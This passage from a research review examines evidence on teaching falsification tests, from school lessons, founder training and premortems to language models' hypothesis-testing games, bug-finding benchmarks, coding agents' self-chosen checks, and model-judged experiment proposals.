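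*Teaching the control-of-variables strategy* (Schwichow, Croker and colleagues, 2016) combined 72 other studies of such lessons, with 5,355 students. On average, teaching raised scores by 0.61 standard deviations, enough for a typical taught student to outscore about 73% of untaught students. A 1988 review had found an average effect of 0.73, but this fell to 0.61 when Schwichow and colleagues removed a few extreme results from that review's studies.

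Lessons worked better when teachers demonstrated good experiments (0.69, compared with 0.48 without demonstrations). They also worked better when teachers first led students to notice a flaw in an experiment (0.80, compared with 0.53). In one study, students predicted which of two balls would bounce higher. The teacher tested this by dropping the balls from different heights, and kept running unfair tests until the students realized that everything except the ball had to stay the same. Nearly all the studies that used this technique also used demonstrations, so it is hard to say which of the two helped.

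Explicitly stating the rule for a good experiment made no clear difference across the 72 studies, but a much smaller hint can sometimes be enough. In *Is Developing Scientific Thinking All About Learning to Control Variables?* (Kuhn and Dean, 2005), suggesting that low-performing sixth graders investigate one factor at a time also made them better at keeping the other factors constant. An assistant could easily make such a suggestion.

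The 0.61 average measures only how well students can design tests. Schwichow and colleagues included a study only if it checked whether students could choose, correct or design a controlled experiment, and they left out scores that mixed this skill with others, such as interpreting data. The average therefore doesn't show whether the students ended up with more accurate beliefs about the world.

Other research suggests the second step is harder. Chen and Klahr describe a study in which people investigated the effects of several factors in 20 sessions over ten weeks. Even at the end, fewer than 75% of the adults' conclusions followed from their evidence, and fewer than 25% of the fourth graders' did.

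Schwichow and colleagues also cite a 2010 experiment that comes closer to comparing tests with verdicts. Students studied a physical concept that conflicted with what they believed, and those who ran their own experiments did worse on a later test of knowledge than those who read about the experiment. Measuring and recording results may have distracted the first group from what the results meant. Reading about an experiment resembles receiving a verdict along with the evidence for it, and here the written account was correct. The result supports giving people an answer when the source is reliable, but users often can't tell whether an assistant is reliable.

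It is also unclear how long the skill lasts. In 87% of the comparisons that Schwichow and colleagues combined, researchers tested the students no later than the day after the teaching ended. The analysis found no difference between immediate and delayed tests, but it included few delayed tests, and in some studies that followed students for a year or more, the benefit had disappeared. Forgetting how to design a test matters less if an assistant proposes a suitable one each time.

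### Teaching founders to test their business ideas

People who start companies have no experimenter to answer their questions with "yes" or "no". *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) reports four randomized trials with 759 firms, most of them early-stage. The first, with 116 firms in Milan, had already appeared as a separate study in 2020. The other three repeated it in Milan, Turin and London.

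Both groups in each trial attended the same number of free training sessions with the same instructors. All the founders learned to map out a business model, interview customers, run surveys and compare two versions of a product. The control group could use these tools however it liked. The instructors taught the other group to state a theory of why the business would work, derive hypotheses from it, test them and revise their beliefs.

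For example, a founder in London who sold consumer electronics believed that customers cared about solving a problem, not about technical details. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and others simply as products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

The design isolates the habit of testing better than the school studies do, because both groups had the same tools and received useful feedback. The groups differed in how they learned to use the tools, not in whether someone told them their ideas were good or bad, so the design doesn't compare tests with verdicts.

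The training changed how founders worked, but only slightly. Research assistants phoned them about every four weeks, for up to 16 months (nine in London), and rated from 0 to 5 how far they used theories, hypotheses and tests. The training raised the average rating by 0.32 points. This shows that founders took up the habit of testing, but the rating doesn't measure how good their tests were.

The table shows the effects on their decisions and revenue. A major change of course means a new type of customer or a substantially different offer. The *p*-value in brackets is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the training had no effect.

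| Trial | Firms | Probability of abandoning the project | Number of major changes of course | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points (0.65) | +0.26 (0.02) | +€10,799 (0.13) |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points (0.04) | +0.01 (0.86) | +€1,517 (0.14) |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points (0.08) | −0.47 (0.19) | +€3,254 (0.03) |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points (0.04) | −0.04 (0.59) | +€12,228 (0.16) |
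| All four | 759 | +9.8 points (0.001) | −0.05 (0.49) | +€6,999 (0.03) |

The effect on abandoning projects is the most convincing. About a third of all the firms gave up during the study, and the training raised the probability of giving up by almost ten percentage points. Trained founders also gave up about 2.7 weeks earlier on average.

The training's effect on how often founders change course is less certain, because the researchers have reported it differently over time. The 2020 study reported that trained founders changed course more often. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, a working paper on the same 759 firms, reported fewer changes. The published version finds no overall difference in the number of changes, but the training made founders 8.3 percentage points more likely to change course exactly once and 3.7 points less likely to do so more than twice.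 Camuffo and colleagues came up with their explanation for this pattern after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested in a new trial.

Founders' decisions to abandon projects don't show whether training made them better at recognizing bad ideas. Abandoning a project is the right decision only if it would have failed, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the founder had continued. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that the training helps founders find promising ideas sooner and makes them demand stronger evidence before they commit to one. They infer that the second effect had more influence on whether founders gave up.

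People who learn to demand more evidence can end up rejecting more ideas without getting better at telling good ones from bad. Suppose 20 out of 100 founders have ideas that would succeed, and training leads ten more founders to quit. If all ten had ideas that would have failed, the training has improved their judgment. If two of the ten had ideas that would have succeeded, the same proportion as in the whole group, the training has only made founders more cautious about ideas in general.

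Revenue is an indirect way to check whether trained founders were abandoning their best ideas, since they would probably earn less if they were. Trained firms earned about €7,000 more on average, a large difference when the average firm earned €15,753. But many firms earned nothing, while one increased its revenue by nearly €1.5 million. Each group had about 380 firms, so that firm alone adds about €3,900 to its group's average, which is more than half of the difference if it was one of the trained firms.

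## Does imagining failure in advance reveal what to test?

A founder who has learned to test ideas still has to decide which of a plan's assumptions to test first. One way to find candidates is a premortem, in which planners imagine that the plan has already failed and explain why. Their explanations can reveal weak assumptions, but they still have to be turned into tests. For example, "customers lost interest" describes a possible failure but doesn't specify a result that would show whether it is happening.

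### How a premortem works

The psychologist Gary Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, described the method for business teams. After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally keep quiet about. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one new reason each until the list is complete. After the meeting, the manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

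Klein recommends premortems partly because they make finding fault the assigned task. He argues that projects often fail because people with doubts are reluctant to voice them during planning. In one of his examples, a team was planning to put computer algorithms on military laptops. During the premortem, a man who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the machines. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

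The team in that story already knew about both the problem and the solution. An assistant advising one person has no silent colleagues to draw out, so it loses some of this benefit. But the pressure of a group may also lead people to prefer a clever reason to a likely one. McDermott (2023), who took part in one of Klein's sessions as a new graduate, remembers that it got everyone talking, but also remembers feeling pressure to say something insightful.

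### What the 30% figure measures

Klein cited a single study, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He wrote that people became 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for an outcome when they imagined it had already happened. People who recommend premortems often quote this figure, but Klein misstated the study.

*The premortem*, Collins's short review of the evidence, describes an experiment in which Mitchell and colleagues asked some people to imagine that an event had definitely happened and others to consider that it might happen. Those who imagined that it had happened gave about 30% more reasons for it. The researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality, so the study can't show that people identified more reasons correctly.

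If one group lists 10 reasons and the other lists 13, the three extra reasons may be real dangers or far-fetched ones. A longer list gives a planner more to choose from, but also more ways to choose badly when there is time for only two checks. To measure whether the reasons are correct, researchers would need a case whose real problems they already knew.

A 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff came close to this. According to Collins, 101 experienced program managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a fuse to a torpedo so that it would explode near its target instead of only on contact. Some teams learned to run a premortem and others to brainstorm, and each had 45 minutes to identify risks. A panel of senior faculty then scored the risks without knowing which technique had produced them.

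The premortem teams found more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible. The scenario came from a real project, and they were also better at spotting potentially catastrophic risks that were missed in the real project. This is stronger evidence than a count of reasons, though it comes from one project and no more than 25 teams. The panel's standard also excluded plausible but unoriginal risks, even though an obvious risk may be the one most worth testing.

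*Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) summarizes a similar result from an experiment by Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa with 111 auditors from a large accounting firm. Those who held a premortem identified more and better fraud risks than those who brainstormed.

### Lower confidence and better judgment

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu epidemic. The students either held a premortem, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, critiqued the plan freely, or served as a control group. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

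Lower confidence is not necessarily more accurate. Suppose a planner gives each of ten plans a 90% chance of success, and six succeed. If premortems had lowered every estimate to 60%, the planner would have been right on average but still unable to tell which four plans would fail. The estimates for the six sound plans would have moved further from the truth. The flu experiment measured students' confidence in one plan but not whether the plan would have worked, so it can't show even an improvement on average. The recovery in confidence is just as hard to interpret, because the students may have repaired the plan or only reassured themselves.

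The experiment also compared several ways for students to criticize a plan themselves. None of the five conditions gave them an adviser's verdict, so the experiment doesn't show whether a verdict would have helped them judge the plan better.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar fall in confidence when 53 students assessed a university's response to a security breach. The premortem lowered confidence more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, premortems had about the same effect whether students worked alone or in groups. This is encouraging for a person working alone with an assistant, but an experiment this small could easily miss a difference.

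A field experiment at Michigan Tech measured performance as well. *Premortem light* (2016) reports that 48 army cadets (52 in a fuller 2017 account) completed six unfamiliar outdoor challenges in small teams. Each team used a short premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the rest. With the premortem, teams made better plans and fewer errors, were less likely to fixate while solving a problem, and took no longer overall.

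Because each team tried both methods, differences in ability between teams are unlikely to explain the result. But the cadets' usual method may have been weak. Later experiments at Michigan Tech compared the premortem with a more demanding alternative, in which people considered the worst case. When 72 members of university organizations assessed their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions, though of different kinds. When 82 people assessed a complex, unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. Its advantage therefore seems to depend on the plan and on what people would otherwise have done.

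Workplace reports are favorable but harder to interpret. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site. It lists premortems as a best practice that greatly improved teams' ability to identify risks, but this doesn't establish that the projects turned out better.

### When people blame bad luck

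In a premortem, people may give reasons for failure that they can do nothing about. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants in total. People predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or solved word puzzles. Some imagined doing badly and explained why. The comparison groups imagined doing well, imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or were not asked to imagine a result.

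The premortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also led people to attribute more of their imagined results to causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. Some of those explanations may have been right, since people predicting a basketball game don't control the players. But the comparison groups faced the same tasks, so the tasks alone don't explain the difference.

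This tendency makes a premortem less useful for finding tests. Someone who expects to miss a fitness goal through "bad luck" has nothing to check, but if they expect to skip the gym whenever work gets busy, they can look up what happened in the last three busy weeks. An assistant could therefore ask for at least one cause the user can check.

Gandhi and colleagues also gave people a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction. The premortem made no difference to whether they took that chance. But Dickinson describes a study of 187 students in which teams that held premortems did act to improve their results. If listing reasons for failure doesn't reliably lead people to investigate them, an assistant needs to also propose a check.

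### Turning a failure story into a test

Klein wrote that a premortem makes a team more alert to early signs of trouble, but he didn't include a step for naming those signs. Some later guides do. The last step in a guide from The Uncertainty Project is to identify risks that need a remedy and assumptions that need a test. Product on Purpose's *Premortem* (2026), a set of instructions for AI agents, requires an early signal, a remedy, a person responsible and a "kill criterion" for stopping for each main cause of failure. Its stated reason is that a bare list of risks only makes people feel better.

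For example, a company choosing a database for the next five years could imagine that the new database has failed and look for causes it could check this week. The table gives three invented causes.

| Imagined cause | Early sign | Cheap check | Threshold for changing the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches became too slow as orders piled up | Search times rise every month | Fill a trial copy with five years of made-up orders and time the 20 most common searches | Any search takes more than two seconds |
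| Staff went back to their old spreadsheets | New entries keep appearing in the spreadsheets | Ask five employees to do a morning's work in the trial copy | Two or more give up on it |
| The supplier doubled its price | The supplier announces a new price list | None, but the company can ask for a price cap in the contract | The supplier refuses a cap |

The first cause leads to a falsification test of the claim that the database will stay fast enough. If the company has two million orders and adds two million a year, the trial copy needs 12 million. Before timing searches on that copy, the company should time the same searches on today's two million orders. If those searches are also slow, the trial computer may be at fault. The third cause has no such test because nobody can observe the supplier's future prices, so the company has to protect itself in another way.

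Suppose the company gives the first cause a 20% chance. If searches would become too slow, the trial shows a slow search 90% of the time. If they wouldn't, it still shows one 10% of the time, perhaps because the trial computer is weaker than the real one. A slow search has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it raises the chance of this failure from 20% to 69%. If every search is fast, the chance falls to 3%.

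A slow search changes the whole plan's chance of success more than a clean result does. Suppose the other causes together have a 25% chance of sinking the plan, regardless of how the searches perform. Before the trial, the chance of success is 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%. A slow search lowers it to 23%, but a clean result raises it only to 73%, because the other causes remain. The calculation also omits causes that nobody imagined. A clean result is therefore good evidence about the database's speed but weak evidence for the plan as a whole.

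The company needs to set the two-second threshold and write it down before the trial, because a manager who has already announced the new database may otherwise decide that a three-second search is fast enough. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) ran premortems on government strategy in a trusted group without a written record, partly because the results might leak. Keeping no record may help people speak freely, but it also makes a threshold easier to forget or change later.

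Miller and Rosenblum also warn that participants can use a premortem to weaken or delay a plan in a futile effort to remove all risk. Similarly, a company that imagines 30 causes and tests every one may never choose a database. Klein's later course, ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems*, includes a technique for ranking possible failures and another for weighing the risks of acting against those of doing nothing. The company could start with the most likely and most damaging causes that it can test with little effort.

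### Premortems by language models

A language model can list imagined failures in seconds, but the premortem studies described so far tested people. Product on Purpose acknowledges that none of the evidence behind its instructions concerns a premortem run by or with an AI agent.

Veinott and Lehman (2024), in *Adaptive Planning*, compared the reasons that students and GPT-4, a model now several generations old, gave for the failure of the same plan. They describe this qualitative comparison as a first step. A close match would show only that the model's reasons resembled the students', since both lists could miss the plan's real weakness. A stricter study could use finished projects that the model had not seen in training and count how often the model's proposed checks would have exposed the real problem in time.

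In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to imagine failure for a different purpose. They taught the models to list the harms an answer might cause, analyze the consequences, and then write the answer under constraints meant to prevent those harms. They tested the models on harmful requests about medicine, law and finance, and had three other language models rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. One small model's average rating fell from 3.12 before training to 1.22 after it, compared with 1.62 after more ordinary safety training.

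Here the imagined failures changed the model's answer but gave the user nothing to check. If a user asked about a dose of medicine, such a model might add a warning in case the patient is a child. A test would be to compare the child's weight with the minimum on the label. Kim and colleagues also rewarded the model during reinforcement learning only for the safety of its final answer, so it could list the wrong harms and still score well.

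## Do language models try to disprove their own guesses?

To suggest a good falsification test, an assistant has to think of a result that would show its own suspicion is wrong. Researchers have measured this skill with puzzles and programming problems that have known answers, so they can score both the tests a model chooses and the conclusion it reaches. The model gets the results of its own tests and no user is involved, so these experiments can't show whether a user would do better with a test than with a verdict.

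### A number game for models

*Failing to Falsify* turned Wason's number task into a game for language models. The model is given three numbers that fit a hidden rule. It guesses the rule, proposes three new numbers, is told whether they fit, and guesses again, for 45 rounds. It is never told whether a guess is right. A game counts as a success if any guess matches the hidden rule, even if the model later abandons that guess.

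The researchers scored the models on 80 games. Each starting set fits four rules, each of which is the hidden rule in one game. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3".

The researchers compared each set a model tested with the guess it had just stated, then divided the number of negative tests by the number of positive tests. When the models were given only the rules of the game, this ratio was between 0.14 and 0.72, so all of them ran more positive tests than negative ones. Wason counted differently, so his students' ratios can't be compared directly with these.

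*Failing to Falsify* treats a low ratio as confirmation bias, but Klayman and Ha showed that a positive test can also refute a guess. For example, the set 3, 5, 7 would refute the guess "all odd" if the hidden rule were "mixed signs", but it is counted in the ratio as a confirming test.

The researchers then added one of the two instructions that psychologists had developed for people, Dual-Goal or thinking in opposites. They report that these raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but those averages pool the two instructions and cover only six of the study's eleven settings (eight models, three of which played in two modes). In those six, the model used a reasoning mode, writing out its thinking before each move. In the other five, it replied at once with a few words. The table gives averages calculated from the success rate in each setting.

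| Settings | No added instruction | Thinking in opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six in reasoning mode | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five in standard mode | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| All eleven | 32% | 41% | 37% |

In standard mode, the Dual-Goal instruction made the models worse on average. Part of the decline came before any testing. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B named the right rule with its first guess in 22.5% of games without the instruction and 10% with it. With the instruction, it never found a rule after a failed first guess, despite having 45 tests. Stating two rules in one short reply may have been too hard for a model with no room to work them out.

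Thinking in opposites helped on average in both modes. In the standard settings, it doubled the share of games that models solved after at least one test, from 7% to 14%.

### Do negative tests cause success?

Within each mode, models with higher ratios found the rule more often. Other results from the same study don't fit well with the explanation that negative tests helped them.

Switching from standard to reasoning mode raised the share of rules Qwen3-14B found from 23% to 34%, but lowered its ratio from 0.72 to 0.19. The smaller and larger Qwen3 models also found more rules and had lower ratios in reasoning mode. Reasoning may have helped them come up with better guesses or learn more from each answer.

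The instruction to think in opposites changes which tests a model picks and also explains how to read the results. If a set still fits the rule after the model reverses a feature, that feature probably doesn't matter. In standard mode, the instruction raised success without clearly changing the ratio, so better reading of the results could account for some of the gain.

The researchers came closest to isolating the effect of the tests by giving three Qwen3 models a list of possible rules and telling them that all were equally likely. Each game allowed five guesses and four tests. For the two larger models, thinking in opposites roughly doubled the ratio, from 0.87 to 1.91 and from 1.00 to 2.05. The success rate stayed at 79% for one and rose from 77% to 79% for the other. The smallest model's success rate rose from 69% to 78%. The researchers suggest that this version of the game was too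 easy to show a larger effect.

Expected information gain offers another explanation. If 12 rules are equally likely, the best test is a set that fits six of them and violates the other six. That test yields one bit of information whether or not it fits the model's current guess, but the ratio measures only whether tests fit that guess. A model with several candidate rules should look for a test that splits them, and counting negative tests is a poor way to check whether it does.

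*Failing to Falsify* repeated the comparison with a machine that turns on when certain objects are placed on it. The models had to work out which of four or eight objects mattered and how they combined. Thinking in opposites raised success by about nine percentage points in reasoning mode and made no clear difference in standard mode. More than half of the gain came from one model, Qwen3-32B, which improved from 57% to 86%.

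### When the first guess is too narrow

Negative tests have a clearer advantage in the games built by Bertolazzi and colleagues, because the first guess is usually too narrow. In one game, the hidden rule is "animal", but the three starting examples are a bat, a seabird and a tarsier, so a model may well guess "vertebrate".

As in Wason's task, only a negative test that fits the hidden rule can expose the error. An ant, a wasp and a beetle would refute the guess "vertebrate", but a spoon, a hammer and a chair would not. The best negative tests are therefore usually examples that only just fail to fit the guess.

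Twelve models each played 100 games of up to 20 turns. On each turn, a model could test three items or announce the rule, and it learned if an announced rule was wrong. A separate copy of the same model acted as referee. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding the rule in 75% of games, and the best model without a reasoning mode found it in 41%. The smallest models did poorly even with reasoning, with GPT-5-Nano finding the rule in 12% of games.

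The more successful models relied less on positive tests. About a quarter (27%) of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without a reasoning mode. The same pattern appeared within individual models. GPT-5.2-Chat used positive tests 20% of the time in games it won and 50% of the time in games it lost. A regression on all 1,200 games implies that a typical model would win about 88% of games with only negative tests and 10% with only positive ones. Mistakes by the referee made no clear difference.

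Those percentages probably overstate what a change of strategy would achieve, because the regression controls for the model but not for the game's difficulty. Games about artifacts, such as tools and clothing, had both the lowest success rates and the most positive tests, so difficulty may have affected both. There is still a logical reason to think strategy matters, because nearly all the models had too narrow a guess on more than half of their test turns, and a positive test cannot reveal that error.

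Poor guesses also contributed to the failures. In lost games, models more often held a guess that only partly overlapped with the hidden rule. They also guessed rules about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one such guess in 92% of the games it lost. Models can also fail by continuing to doubt a correct guess. Some of the stronger ones found the right rule but then abandoned it or ran out of turns before announcing it.

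Llama-4-Maverick announced almost seven rules per game, mostly ran positive tests between them, and relied on the referee to reject its wrong answers. An assistant that worked this way would give a user one verdict after another, and the user might not be able to tell which were wrong.

### Finding the input that breaks a program

Finding an input that makes an incorrect program fail is a more practical version of the task, because one such input refutes the claim that the program is correct.

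*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 subtly wrong programs submitted to programming contests. Human experts had found an input that made each program fail. The model had to write code that produces such an input, and a computer could check the input by running the program on it.

OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the strongest models tested, broke fewer than 9% of the programs when it could run code and see the results. It could solve an estimated 48% of the same problems from scratch. This challenges the common assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one. But the estimate is based on contest ratings, and the benchmark deliberately selects programs with faults that are hard to see.

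Access to a correct solution did not reliably help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate fell from 8.0% to 3.4% when it had one. DeepSeek V3's rose from 2.7% to 15.1% when it had both a correct solution and a random search through possible inputs. Part of the difficulty may therefore be working out, by reading two programs, where they will produce different outputs.

Those scores are from models of early 2025. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, built an agent that probes a program with small inputs, looks for a weakness, and then writes code to produce an input that exploits it. The agent broke 64.8% of the wrong programs it was given when running on DeepSeek V3.2, and 51.4% when running on GPT-5-Mini.

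These results are not directly comparable with REFUTE's. The wrong programs came from a different collection, the agent was built specifically to break programs, and making a program crash or run out of time also counted as a success. No single component of the agent was essential, since GPT-5-Mini still broke at least 46.6% of the programs when the researchers removed any one of them. Reasoning mattered much more. DeepSeek V3.2 broke only 23.8% of the programs with its reasoning mode off.

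Shi and colleagues also added the agent's failing inputs to an existing test collection. On 1,000 problems with standard grading, the false-pass rate fell from 14.3% to 3.7%, while the share of correct programs that passed stayed at about 96%. A pass therefore gives an overseer much stronger evidence that a program is correct, with the likelihood ratio rising from about 7 to 26.

For every problem, the agent had a verified solution that supplied the right output for each input. An assistant usually lacks this advantage. For example, a developer with a slow web page has no second copy that is known to work properly.

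### The tests that coding agents choose for themselves

The models in the contest experiments looked for failing inputs because that was the task. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied the checks that a coding agent chose to run while repairing real software. The agent used GPT-5.6-Sol and made several attempts to fix each of 110 reported bugs.

Suppose a program writes dates in the wrong format for some countries. The agent changes the code and then checks that the output is text. The check passes, but it would also have passed before the change. Xu and Wu looked for such cases by rerunning each passing check on the original, faulty code.

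Of the 2,548 passing checks that could be compared in this way, 46% did not distinguish the repaired code from the faulty code. Such a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it is almost no evidence that the bug is gone. These checks can still be useful, since most confirm that the repair has not broken something else. More worryingly, in 23.8% of ordinary attempts, the agent submitted a repair whose passing checks were all of this kind.

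Xu and Wu then tried two ways to improve the checks. In some attempts, after a check passed, they gave the agent a general reminder to consider whether the check could detect the reported bug. In others, they also told the agent whether the same check passed on the faulty code.

| Share of attempts | No message | General reminder | Result on the faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparable passing checks failed to distinguish the repair | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
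| At least one check exposed the bug | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| The repair passed the official tests | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

Information about the faulty code led to better checks but not to noticeably better repairs. Compared with the reminder, its effect on the rate of successful repairs was 0.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3.7 to 4.7). Yet across all attempts, the quality of the checks helped predict which repairs would succeed. Difficult bugs may be hard both to test and to fix, which would produce that link even if better checks didn't improve repairs.

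Better checks may still help the reviewer who has to approve the repair. If the agent reports that a check failed on the old code and passes on the new code, the reviewer has some evidence about the bug, which a report of only "the tests pass" may not provide.

A check that exposes a bug can still lead a reviewer to reject a different, correct fix. Of the checks that failed on the faulty code and passed on the agent's fix, 27% also failed on the developers' own fix because they depended on details of the agent's solution.

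Some benchmarks now require a test alongside the verdict. *Active-SWE* (2026) tests coding agents on fixing bugs that nobody has reported. Any further bugs an agent claims to have found count only if a generated test reproduces them.

### From games to conversation

A high score in one of these games shows that a model can choose useful tests when the task requires them. In an ordinary conversation, a user might ask why a page is slow without mentioning tests. The assistant has to decide that a test is worth proposing, then find one that this user has the time, skill and permission to run. The games don't measure either skill, because the model can run any test without effort or permission and gets the result at once.

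Models may also tend to answer when they should be testing. In a sample of games from *Failing to Falsify*, the researchers had to repeat their request on 36% to 47% of turns across the reasoning settings they checked. The most common reason was that the model had stated a rule when it was supposed to propose a test. The model may have just confused the two kinds of turn, since they alternated. Still, the result shows that a model that can choose a test won't always propose one.

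Skill in one game is only a moderate guide to skill in another. *Failing to Falsify* tested nine settings on both the number game and the machine game, with the same pattern of turns. The rank correlation between their success rates in the two games, calculated from the published figures, is 0.56, where 1 would mean the same order in both. Llama-3.3-70B found 21% of the number rules but solved 78% of the machine games, second only to QwQ-32B. The two games are far more like each other than either is like an ordinary question.

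Knowledge of the subject also seems to matter. In the experiment by Bertolazzi and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Chat won every game about animals, but most models won at most 30% of the games about artifacts. An assistant that tests its guesses well in one field may be much less useful in another where it can't think of near misses.

Xu and Wu's study is the closest to everyday use, since the agent worked on real bugs and chose its own checks. It also suggests that an assistant's setup can matter as much as the model. When the agent had to plan its work and verify the result before submitting, 8.3% of attempts had only uninformative passes, compared with 18.9% on the same 20 bugs without that requirement. With a different model, GPT-5.6-Terra, the share started at 40.5%, and the general reminder alone lowered it by 7.5 points. Both comparisons are small, and in both the agent was testing its own work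 rather than advising a person.

A direct study could use faults that engineers have already traced to a known cause. Researchers would give each model only the user's first message and count how often it proposed, without being asked, a test that the user could run and that would have distinguished the real cause from the model's first guess. Comparing those counts with the same models' scores in the games would show whether the scores predict how often models propose useful tests for real problems, such as a slow web page.

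## Can language models design decisive experiments for open research questions?

When researchers hide a rule for a model to find, they can check whether the model's tests led to it. Nobody knows the answer to an open research question, so evaluators need another way to decide whether a proposed experiment is good. Some ask a second language model to judge it, and some compare it with an experiment that scientists have published. Others use simulated worlds or past data, where they know the answer but the model doesn't.

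One of these evaluations measures how well the same models both judge claims and choose experiments, but none compares users who receive a proposed test with users who receive a verdict.

### Proposals judged on paper

*What Proves You Wrong* describes Lit2Test, the benchmark that comes closest to testing the kind of answer this proposal would train an assistant to give. The researchers sorted 800 machine-learning papers into 200 groups of four. The papers in each group share a topic but leave a disagreement that a small experiment could settle. In a group about long documents, for example, one paper reports that models invent fewer facts if they retrieve relevant passages before reasoning about them. Another suggests that retrieving more text is enough. The open question is whether the two-step method helps more than extra retrieval alone.

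Four models each wrote one proposal for every group, and each proposal had six required fields. The right-hand column of the table shows how those fields could be filled in for the slow web page, using invented thresholds.

| Field | What the model must state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literature gap | A disagreement or unanswered question in the papers | Nobody has separated the query's share of the delay from the drawing's |
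| Hypothesis | A specific claim, with its mechanism and the difference it predicts | The page is slow because it waits for the query |
| Minimal test | The smallest experiment that could tell the hypothesis from its rivals | Feed the page a saved copy of the query's results |
| Decisive metric | The one measurement that settles the question | Loading time |
| Supporting result | What would confirm the hypothesis | Loading time falls by at least half |
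| Falsifying result | What would reject it | Loading time falls by less than 10% |

The choice of decisive metric matters because some metrics would improve whatever the cause. In one pair of proposals with nearly the same hypothesis, the one that measured the proposed cause directly beat the one that relied on a general score, which would rise under many explanations.

A model judge is a language model used to grade or compare other models' outputs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro served as the judge here, deciding which of two proposals for the same group was better. It was not told which models had written them. With four models, each group had six pairs of proposals, for 1,200 comparisons in all. Gemini judged each pair twice, in opposite orders, because the order of the answers often affects a model judge's choice. It chose the same winner both times in 950 comparisons. In the other 250, its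 choice changed with the order or it called at least one tie.

GPT-5.2 came first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A second judge, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, produced the same ranking. Some gaps are much more certain than others. GPT-5.2 beat DeepSeek-V3.2 by 180 comparisons to 4, with 16 unsettled, but it beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by only 90 to 38, with 72 unsettled. If every unsettled comparison had gone to the lower-ranked model, Claude would have overtaken GPT-5.2, and DeepSeek would have overtaken GLM-5.

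Three senior computer science students checked part of the ranking by comparing 90 pairs. The judge had been consistent on 60 of those pairs. The students reached a clear majority on 39 of the 60, and their majority choice matched the judge's on 34 of the 39 (87%). That percentage leaves out the 21 pairs on which the students had no clear favorite. The students also often disagreed with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

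The students' choices still ranked the four models in the same order. Averaging over many proposals can produce a dependable ranking of models even when judgments of single proposals are unreliable. An overseer who has to approve one experiment doesn't benefit from that averaging.

### Easy to falsify, harder to run

The researchers also asked the judge to score 90 pairs of proposals separately on five qualities. The proposals differed most in feasibility, meaning how small and practical the test was, and very little in falsifiability. The judge called a tie on falsifiability in 147 of 180 judgments, and falsifiability was the only deciding quality in one.

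Every model was instructed to name a falsifying result, so the result doesn't show that models offer falsification tests unprompted. Feasibility also mattered partly because the judge was instructed to reward a minimal test and penalize large, unfocused programs. Even so, the proposals generally contained an acceptable falsifying result, which suggests that an assistant is likely to need the most help with finding a check that is practical for the user to run.

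In another comparison, the judge saw proposals with and without their falsifying result and did not systematically prefer the complete version. The researchers conclude that requiring a falsifying result makes a proposal easier to audit but not better. However, the rest of each proposal stayed the same, so the comparison can't show whether having to name a falsifying result leads a model to think of a better test.

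When the researchers replaced a sound falsifying result with an obviously defective one, the judge chose the original proposal in all 40 comparisons. A model evaluated by this judge would therefore lose more by writing a poor falsifying result than by leaving it out.

### Comparing a plan with the published one

*Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared experiments planned by language models with published ones. It gave seven models the task, related work and method from each of 300 machine-learning papers, but not the experiments. The models had to plan the main experiments, further analyses, and ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time to see whether it matters. They also had to choose the datasets, metrics, and rival methods to compare against. A model judge scored each of these six parts from 0 to 5 against the paper's own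 design, with an automatic zero for serious flaws such as an invented dataset.

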